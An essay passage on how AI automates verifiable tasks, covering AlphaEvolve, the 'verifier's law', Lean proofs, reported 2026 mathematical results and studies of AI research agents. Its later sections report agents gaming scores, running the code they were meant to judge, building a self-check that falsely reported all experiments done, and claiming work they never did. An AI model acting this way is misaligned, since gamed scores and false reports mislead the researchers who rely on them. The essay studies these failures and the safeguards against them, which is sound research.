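Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. The most famous case is multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a way to use 48. In March 2026, as Znews reported in *Google gây sốc*, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each, breaking records that had stood for 6 to 20 years. One of these numbers is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party includes either 3 mutual acquaintances or 13 mutual strangers, and it is now known to be at least 61.

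By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool at Google. DeepMind reports in a follow-up that in two days the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also helped to cut errors in finding genetic variants by 30 per cent. Google began selling AlphaEvolve to the public in July. In the announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026), Anant Nawalgaria and Laurynas Tamulevičius list results from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its large models after the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Google chose which customers to present, so the list does not show how often the method fails. The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matches or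 beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems.

Two projects from the autumn of 2026 show how automating a task depends on finding a usable test. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 design circuits for quantum computers, and a separate program checked each design and calculated the resources it required. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) explains that ordinary computers could test these circuits efficiently, so the researchers did not need a quantum computer for every attempt. In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's designs needed both fewer operations and less memory than the designs used for comparison. Google DeepMind wanted to improve circuits that no existing machine can test. Before its teams of Gemini 4 agents could share a proposal with other teams, they therefore had to supply a mathematical proof that a program could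 check. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that the resources required for one circuit, which simulates nuclear fusion, fell by a factor of 11.8.

### The claim that AI learns what people can check

Several AI researchers have based predictions on this experience. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy (2025), in the blog post *Verifiability*, writes that traditional programs easily automate what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what people can verify. He expects AI to progress rapidly in mathematics and code, possibly surpassing the best experts, and more slowly in creative and strategic work.

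Wei lists five conditions for a good verifier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows real quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Karpathy adds that the learner must be able to restart from the same position. These conditions help because a neural network learns from many small corrections, and each condition either increases their number or makes them more accurate.

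A check is more useful for training if it can rank wrong answers as well as identify right ones. Anyone can check a proposed factor of a large number with one division, but the result doesn't show whether one wrong guess is closer than another. A learner that never succeeds at such a task gets no reward to learn from, however easy the check is. Wei points out that trainers can work around pass-or-fail scoring by averaging over many examples, but this helps only if some attempts pass.

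People can also make a task easier to check with preparation beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. How easy a task is to check therefore depends partly on how much preparation people have done, and can improve while the task stays the same.

As evidence, Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. Wei also mentions that benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence. If researchers mostly measure checkable tasks, they will mostly see progress on those tasks, even if AI is also improving at others. Companies also have commercial reasons to train models on code, apart from how easily it can be checked. The mechanism is still convincing, and AlphaEvolve's record fits it, but the benchmarks don't give us a fair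 comparison between tasks with good verifiers and tasks without them.

Checkability does have an advantage over Susskind's "routinisable" for forecasting, because we can ask whether a task meets Wei's conditions before anyone has automated it. Nobody can confirm that a task is routinisable until a machine does it.

### A sudoku, a software patch, an essay and a business strategy

Here is how four tasks do on Wei's conditions:

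| Condition | Sudoku | Software patch | Essay | Business strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Complete | Fairly wide | Partial | Partial |
| Fast check | Yes | Usually | No | No, often years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many readers | No |
| Score follows quality | Exactly | As far as the tests go | Loosely | Loosely, because of luck |
| Solutions can be ranked | By rules broken | By tests passed | Roughly | By profit, eventually |

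The sudoku meets every condition. To check a finished grid, a program confirms that every row, column and block contains each digit once and that the original clues are still there. But programmers didn't need machine learning to solve sudoku, because a short program that tries digits and backtracks can solve an ordinary puzzle quickly. When a task is easy to specify and verify, the older method of programming the steps directly often takes fewer resources.

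The claim is most useful for software patches, which are changes that repair faults. Tests run quickly and in parallel, and they have let developers train models that now write much of the leading companies' code. But tests don't cover everything a good patch needs. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working. A layperson can see that photographs load, but not whether the passwords are safe or whether the site can handle ten times the traffic. AlphaEvolve achieved a 32 per cent speedup in a component that runs inside most language models. The evaluator compared the new code with the old on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. A director at the software company JetBrains, quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, also says that its engineers are still responsible for the benchmark,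 the review and the decision to release.

Language models write fluent essays even though essays are hard to verify, which counts against the claim if it is about what AI can do at all. Readers disagree about what makes an essay good, and Wei acknowledges that checking every statement in one can take longer than writing it. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, makes a similar point about scientific papers, which AI can now write in minutes but which still take reviewers hours. Models learned to write essays mostly by imitating examples of human text, and Karpathy allows for this by naming imitation and generalisation as weaker routes for tasks that people cannot verify. The claim is more plausible if it is about how far and how fast AI improves beyond the examples it learned from. Without a reliable score, it is also hard to know how much an essay-writing model has improved.

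A business strategy is the hardest to check, even though profit is a number that anyone can read. The profit may arrive years later, and the company can try only one strategy at a time and can't go back to the same market. When a strategy works, people still argue about whether it was skill or luck. Parts of the job are much easier to check. The Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its forecast of demand over the next 28 days and cut the error by more than 5 per cent. The company could score candidate forecasts against past sales, but people still had to decide what counted as a good forecast. They chose a measure that combined the first 7 days with the full 28 and penalised forecasts that were too low, since these leave shelves empty.

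### Whether finding is harder than checking

Nobody has proved that finding answers is harder than checking them in general, although solving a sudoku seems obviously harder than checking one. This is the P versus NP question, the best-known open question in theoretical computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in what computer scientists count as a feasible number of steps. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in a feasible number of steps. Deciding whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is a problem in NP, because a correctly completed grid is such evidence.

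Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that solves a problem can check a "yes" by solving it again. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most experts think not, because decades of trying have produced no feasible method for any of the hardest problems in NP. Sudoku on grids of any size is one of these hardest problems. A feasible method for it would give one for every other problem in NP, including the problem of whether a mathematical statement has a proof of reasonable length.

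For some everyday tasks, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. The difference in difficulty therefore has to be established for each task, and being able to check answers quickly doesn't guarantee that anyone can find one.

Wei's prediction holds whether or not P equals NP, because it requires answers to be easy to check but not hard to find. A proof that P equals NP, if it gave a practical algorithm, would make checkable tasks easier to automate. If P and NP differ, no feasible algorithm solves every case of the hardest problems in NP. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work that used AlphaEvolve to study this limit, with new results on how hard it is to get close to the shortest route through a set of cities. But as with chess, an answer can be useful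 without being perfect. For example, Google saves computing resources with a one-line rule for packing jobs onto machines, although finding the best packing is also one of these hard problems.

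## What can be specified and checked: mathematics against open-ended research

If machines can take over whatever people can specify and check, mathematics should be the easiest kind of research to automate, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid once someone has written it in a formal language. Most other research has no such check, and in 2026 several teams tested how AI agents perform without one.

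### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in an exact language. The most important one for recent results is Lean, which mathematicians use together with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems already proved in Lean. Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b j k : Nat)
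    (ha : a = 2 * j) (hb : b = 2 * k) :
    a + b = 2 * (j + k) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. `Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and `ha` and `hb` are labels for the assumptions that $a$ is twice $j$ and $b$ is twice $k$. The claim is that $a + b$ is then twice $j + k$. The last line is the proof. `rw` rewrites the claim, replacing $a$ with $2j$ and $b$ with $2k$, so it becomes $2j + 2k = 2(j + k)$. `Nat.mul_add` is the library's name for the rule $x(y + z) = xy + xz$, which turns the right-hand side into $2j + 2k$. The two sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. If the second assumption were $b = 3k$, the sides would be $2j + 3k$ and $2j + 2k$, and Lean would report an error.

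`rw` builds a longer proof in which every step applies a basic rule of logic. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that proof. It doesn't matter who or what found the proof, because the kernel rejects mistakes made by a faulty tool or a language model. Readers still have to trust the kernel. They also have to check for gaps, since Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing step or add their own assumptions, but Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on.

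Putting an ordinary proof into Lean takes a lot of work. Mathematicians write "clearly" or "by a similar argument", and somebody has to supply the missing steps, along with any definitions that Mathlib lacks. Having a machine do this translation is called *autoformalisation*. Lean rejects an incorrect proof, and the machine can try again, but Lean doesn't check whether the statement was translated correctly, and a wrong statement can still have a valid proof. For instance, subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless statement about differences can mean something its author never intended.

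This problem can arise even before the translation. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had taken six hours to solve problem 124 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A proof checker confirmed the proof. But Terence Tao explained, as reported in Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out a condition in two of them. Aristotle solved the version without the condition, which follows from a known result. Somebody who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof. Most open problems don't have a formal statement yet. Left to Solve, a website where people can set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 of them, of which 1,939 have a statement in Lean.

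### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so by that count the model fully solved about 6 per cent of them. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, mostly from a single prompt (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*).

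Only some of these results came with a machine-checked proof. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports 127 problems, about a third. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, and thezvi notes that the withdrawn ones came from a group without Lean proofs. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

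The biggest results came over the next two months, with machine-checked proofs:

- The **local smoothing conjecture**, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day, as the company reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, in every dimension.
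- The **Riemann hypothesis** concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with the company's Claude models. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*.
- **VP ≠ VNP** dates from 1979 and concerns two numbers that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Large determinants are easy to compute. Anthropic's proof of 23 November shows that for permanents, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The paper has 70 pages and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, as therandomarchivist, in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, reports.
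- The **exotic four-dimensional spheres** match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere if one may stretch and bend them continuously, but not if every step must also be smooth. Mathematicians did not know whether such spaces existed until an OpenAI model constructed them in six papers dated 4 December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

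The Riemann proof shows how much a proof assistant can contribute. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof after one day, although nobody could have read its 17 million lines in that time. Anyone who trusts Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, needs to understand only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, to measure how unusual this period was. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a computer can often search for, make up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is not mainly finding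 counterexamples. A ranking by mentions measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance, and AI companies have good reason to pick famous problems. But an eightfold increase over the best previous year, in half the time, is too large to explain that way.

These successes support the first claim, but the Lean check often came after the discovery. In August, for example, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found solutions to ten open problems for about $2,000 of computing. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model formalised the arguments afterwards, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Trainers had rewarded models for solving practice problems with known answers, and the skill carried over to unsolved problems, as the trainers had hoped.

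### Physics calculations with a known answer

Most calculations in physics have no formal proof, but one can compare a result with an answer that an expert has already worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a leading expert a day or less. Many of them adapt a published calculation to a new case. One problem, for example, starts from a published study of a kind of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime and requires a related quantity in four dimensions. One of the study's authors needed about a day to work it out.

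Two correct formulas can look quite different, which makes automatic marking unreliable, so Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead. One specialist's original question asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The benchmark version gives the mass, the speed and the properties of the material, and asks for the rate as a number that is hard to guess.

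GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without internet access, it solved 46. Each agent took the test only once, so small differences between scores mean little. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and no other agent solved it either.

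Physicists usually reach a calculation with a definite answer only late in their research. Before that, they have to build a theory, find a good question to ask of it and turn the question into something they can compute. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is equally interesting. Chandra and colleagues judge current agents to be poor at this, based on experience and conversations rather than measurements.

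### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on more of this earlier work. In their *shadow evaluation*, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

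They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One investigates the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looks for a way to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain type of prediction model. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, and full internet access. The authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

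The agents did the engineering almost without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing set-up and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human researchers had started with.

The agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, on the evidence of small experiments, and argued in its paper that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the human graders' objections, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents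 responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But the graders' complaints were specific. They said, for example, that the agents relied on hand-picked or artificial data, and the agents' own reviewers had made similar complaints.

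### A research problem with a score

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). In an earlier, small-scale attempt at this at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open research problem with a numerical score (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

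The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which stands in for the future difficulty of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $c$ is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and $s$ is its accuracy with only the weak teacher's help. If $w$ is 60 per cent, $c$ is 80 per cent and $s$ is 75 per cent, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

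These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one in the shadow evaluations, so a better model can't explain the difference. The score probably explains much of it. A training run took less than two hours, so an agent with a bad idea soon got a low score, and adding a caveat would not raise it. But the agents also had more money, shared their findings, and started from different research directions assigned by people. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few approaches and made slower progress.

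The methods also did less well on other data and on a larger model. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding data, and one failed on code. When they tried one of the best ideas on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not adapted the idea well enough. Still, the agents had optimised a score on small models, although the researchers' goal was a method that works on large ones.

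In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each kind had several public tests and one that the agents never saw. The best methods did well on the hidden tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

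### Newer models on open problems

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. The closest test of newer models so far is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, for 15 follow-up studies that nobody had yet published. The scientists also listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet, and the agents could read them. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. The judge found that 114 of them breached research integrity, for example because the paper didn't match its code or the agent claimed to have done work it never did.

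The zero understates what the newest models can do, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. In 128 cases the agent had not supplied all the required files or records, though 83 papers also missed the scientific targets. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60 per cent of the conditions specific to each study, the newer Opus 5.5 met 80 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 84 per cent. Astra also passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. An AI applied the scientists' conditions, so this is not a true repeat of the shadow evaluations. That AI was Astra, which may have favoured its own work.

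Lenient self-checking helps explain why the agents didn't meet the written conditions. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. In one attempt, the agent planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but based it on the incomplete schedule, so the program reported 41 out of 41. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a separate program that the agents could not rewrite scored each attempt while the work was going on.

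### Why some goals resist a test

A goal can be hard to turn into a test because the test measures something slightly different. The economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Part of the reason is simple statistics. Suppose a method's score is its true quality plus luck, both measured from their averages and both following a bell curve. Then the expected quality of a method with score $s$ is

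$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_L^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_L$ describe how widely quality and luck vary. If they vary equally, half of any lead in the score is luck. If a hundred methods are equally good, all of the lead is luck, and the best will still score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Wen and colleagues' agents exploited this. They trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

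The agents also used tricks that didn't depend on luck and that none of the researchers had foreseen. Each test question had two possible answers, and the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. An agent could find the right answer by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. This gave correct answers, but the researchers found out nothing about learning from a weak teacher.

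Better tests reduce cheating. Chen and colleagues hid one test from the agents, had another AI read the agents' code, and combined the visible scores so that the result was zero if any one score failed to improve. They caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. But somebody has to design such safeguards for every new goal, and Wen and colleagues now think designing good tests is the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

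Some tests are accurate but slow or expensive. Chen and colleagues' agents could train a model in about half an hour, so they tried between 44 and 221 methods on each problem. If each result took a year, a career would allow perhaps forty attempts. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that in physics, several theories may be consistent and only an experiment can decide between them. Faster reasoning doesn't speed up the experiment.

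Experts may also have no agreed judgement for a test to reproduce. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers rate research proposals that an AI had written. Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Conference reviewers do somewhat better. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI-written papers have passed peer review at a conference and a workshop, but when judgements are this inconsistent, a developer who submits enough papers can expect some to be accepted.

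### What no program can do

These obstacles differ from the limits that mathematicians have proved. The best known of those limits concerns the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. It is closely related to the question Turing settled in 1936. No program can give the correct answer in every case. As with Turing's machine D, anyone who had such a program could use it to build another that stops exactly when the first program's output says it will run forever, which would make that output wrong.

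This rules out any single method that works for every program, but people and machines can still settle particular cases. For example, a program can test whole numbers one by one and stop only if it finds a violation of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof shows that this program will never stop.

No program can solve the halting problem, but nobody has proved a similar limit on judging research proposals or finding good experiments. The obstacles there are that feedback is expensive, scores have loopholes and experts disagree. These obstacles may be permanent in some fields, but better tests and cheaper experiments can reduce them.

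### Choosing good problems

Researchers call the ability to pick promising problems and approaches *taste*. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, relied on mathematicians' opinions to grade open problems by significance, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

One view is that taste can be checked, but only slowly, because a research direction is good if it leads to useful results. Taste would then be skill at forecasting those results, which a machine could learn from past research or replace by trying many directions with little effort. Wen and colleagues lean towards this view. They suggest that if we define taste by the results of the chosen directions, a varied set of attempts may serve just as well, and they found that an elegant idea can do worse than a plain one. Chen and colleagues' finding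 that researchers' ideas gave the agents no advantage also gives some support to this view, although people had already chosen the problems and the tests.

The other view is that choosing a problem partly means deciding what to value, so later results cannot fully settle whether the choice was right. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter warning that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. For them, a solution that nobody understands lacks much of what makes a problem worth solving. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a practical reason to care about understanding, which is that mathematicians who grasped the new ideas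 could use them for other things. This had already happened in May, when an AI settled the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. Within a week, people adapted its technique to settle another important conjecture (kolaking, *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*). But this example also fits the first view, since it shows a proof's value through its later results.

Baig and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that taste is more than personal preference. Agreement among researchers rose from 53 to 68 per cent when they counted only judgements that a researcher had discussed with a colleague and still held with strong confidence. They compared these with the judgements of researchers outside the discussion, so the increase can't simply come from colleagues persuading each other. On the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, researchers agreed about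 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. The study measures only agreement with experts, so testing whether taste predicts how well research turns out would require carrying out both the preferred and the rejected proposals and comparing the results.

Whether later evidence can settle a choice of research direction probably depends on the field. A company that wants a more capable model has a fairly settled aim, so most of its choices between research directions are forecasts that later experiments can confirm or refute. In pure mathematics, the people who choose the problems are also deciding what the subject should aim for. The slow-verifier view therefore fits AI research better than mathematics, even though mathematical proofs are much easier to check.

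## Inventions that speed up inventing

AI can help to improve itself by doing AI research. Few other technologies help to improve themselves in this way, and many inventions that changed whole economies or sciences did not.

### Four ways an invention can matter

A farmer who buys a mechanical corn picker harvests more corn in a day, but the extra corn does not help anyone build a better picker.

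A *general-purpose technology* raises output across the economy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) gives the usual three conditions: many sectors use it, it leads to further inventions in those sectors, and it keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor changed factories, farms, shops and house-building. It gave inventors new products to design, such as the vacuum cleaner, but did little to help them design faster.

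A research tool speeds up invention in some field. The microscope let biologists see bacteria, which led to new branches of medicine. It was much less help in designing the next microscope, which depended on optics and glassmaking.

A few research tools also speed up their own improvement, because the people who improve them use them for that work. Only these tools create a feedback loop; a technology that merely helps to manufacture itself does not. For example, electric motors drive the machines that make electric motors, which makes motors cheaper, but an engineer still has to think of a better design.

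### Hybrid corn and deep learning

The idea of a tool for inventing comes from Griliches (1957), *Hybrid Corn*, a study of why American farmers adopted hybrid seed at such different times. Breeders inbreed corn for several generations to get lines that reliably pass on their traits. These lines grow poorly, but crossing two unrelated ones gives vigorous plants. In the "double cross", which goes back to 1918, breeders cross two of these hybrids to get enough seed to sell. Griliches called this "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to create any number of new varieties.

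Breeders had to use the hybrid method again for every region, since a hybrid suited to Iowa's growing season might fail in Alabama. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948. Seed companies went first to the regions where they expected the most profit. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than the older varieties, but each new one still took years of field trials. Although a good hybrid might give breeders better parent plants, it didn't improve the breeding method.

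Cockburn and colleagues argue that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is also a method of inventing, and one that works in far more fields. They compare it to the optical lens, which was useful in spectacles but mattered more in telescopes and microscopes. They classify technologies by two questions, whether a technology is general-purpose and whether it is a method of inventing. The last column of this table adds the question of the loop:

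| Technology | General-purpose? | Method of inventing? | Speeds up its own improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | No | No | No |
| Self-driving vehicles | Possibly | No | No |
| Software for reading brain scans | No | Yes | No |
| Deep learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, once models could write code |

To test their view, Cockburn and colleagues sorted about 96,000 publications on AI from 1955 to 2015. They found that research on learning systems shifted strongly towards applications after 2009. This shows that scientists in many fields were trying the method, but not that it made them more productive. One of the paper's main examples was Atomwise, a company that uses neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. At the time, no drug found this way had reached the market.

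They also describe a cycle in which improvements to a general-purpose technology lead to inventions in the industries that use it, and those inventions lead to further improvements. Better chips, for instance, make new products possible, and the products increase demand for better chips. This gives companies a reason to pay for more research, but it doesn't make a given research team faster, as a tool that helped improve itself would.

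### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program that translates the text programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Because a compiler is itself a program, programmers can write it in the language it translates and then use it to translate itself. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT did this with a compiler for the language Lisp. They first ran it on an interpreter, a slower program that carries out Lisp text directly, and had it translate its own text into machine instructions.

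Suppose programmers find a trick that makes every compiled program run twice as fast, and add it to the compiler's text. The old compiler translates this text into a new compiler, which produces fast programs but is itself slow because the old compiler made it. The programmers then use the new compiler to translate the same text again, and get a compiler that is fast as well. If they repeat the step once more, they get an exact copy of that fast compiler. Programmers use this as a check, since a difference between the last two versions would point to an error.

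The loop stops after one round because translating a program adds no new ideas to it. To go further, somebody has to think of another improvement, and a faster compiler helps only by shortening the wait to test it.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed building computer tools for people who work on complex problems, with the researchers who built the tools among the first users. Better tools would make the researchers more effective, and they would then build still better tools. He came to call this strategy *bootstrapping*. His laboratory used the system it was developing to write its own programs and reports, and in 1968 it publicly demonstrated the mouse, links between documents, and editing by two people on a shared screen.

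Engelbart's loop covered more of the work than the compiler's, since the tools helped with writing, searching and planning as well as translation. But the tools only assisted people, so the number of good ideas still depended on how many people the laboratory could employ, and better editing software did not increase that number. In the 1970s the laboratory lost much of its funding and many of its staff, some of whom went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

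### Chips that help to design chips

Chip design is the largest of the older loops. Engineers use software running on earlier chips to arrange the parts of a new chip and test the design. Faster chips let the software handle larger designs, which become the next generation of chips.

The semiconductor industry used to estimate how much money advances in chip design methods saved. Its 2001 roadmap (ITRS, 2001) estimated that designing a chip for a hand-held device cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million if design methods had not advanced since 1993. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011) estimated that the hardware design of a much larger chip cost $25.7 million, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the advances made between 1993 and 2009.

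The 2011 figures come from a simple formula:

$$\text{design cost} = \frac{\text{gates on the chip} \times \text{yearly cost of a designer}}{\text{gates one designer completes in a year}}$$

A gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation, and the chip had 48.9 million of them. According to the roadmap, a designer could complete 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million by 2009. At the 2009 rate, the chip takes about 41 designer-years, which implies a cost of about $630,000 per designer-year, including software. At the 1990 rate, it takes about 12,200 designer-years. The two costs differ by a factor of 300 because productivity rose by that factor. A company would have designed a simpler chip rather than pay $7.7 billion.

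Software also accounts for only part of the factor of 300. The roadmap lists each advance with its effect on productivity. Multiplying the entries for reusing finished blocks, which spares designers from redrawing the same circuit, gives a factor of about 18. New design software and modelling methods give about 5. The remaining factor of about 3.3 comes from one engineer carrying a block through every stage and from building chips out of many identical processors. With all the other advances but without the new software and modelling methods, the same formula would put the cost at nearly $130 million. The split is rough, since engineers also need software to reuse blocks.

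The underlying data are weak too. The consultancy Semico reports in *DAC 2011* (2011) that people at an industry conference told it the roadmap's famous cost chart rested on a single design from one company. Semico sells its own market data, so it had an interest in the criticism. But the roadmap itself mentions a Japanese estimate of designers' productivity in 1999 that was six to twelve times higher than its own.

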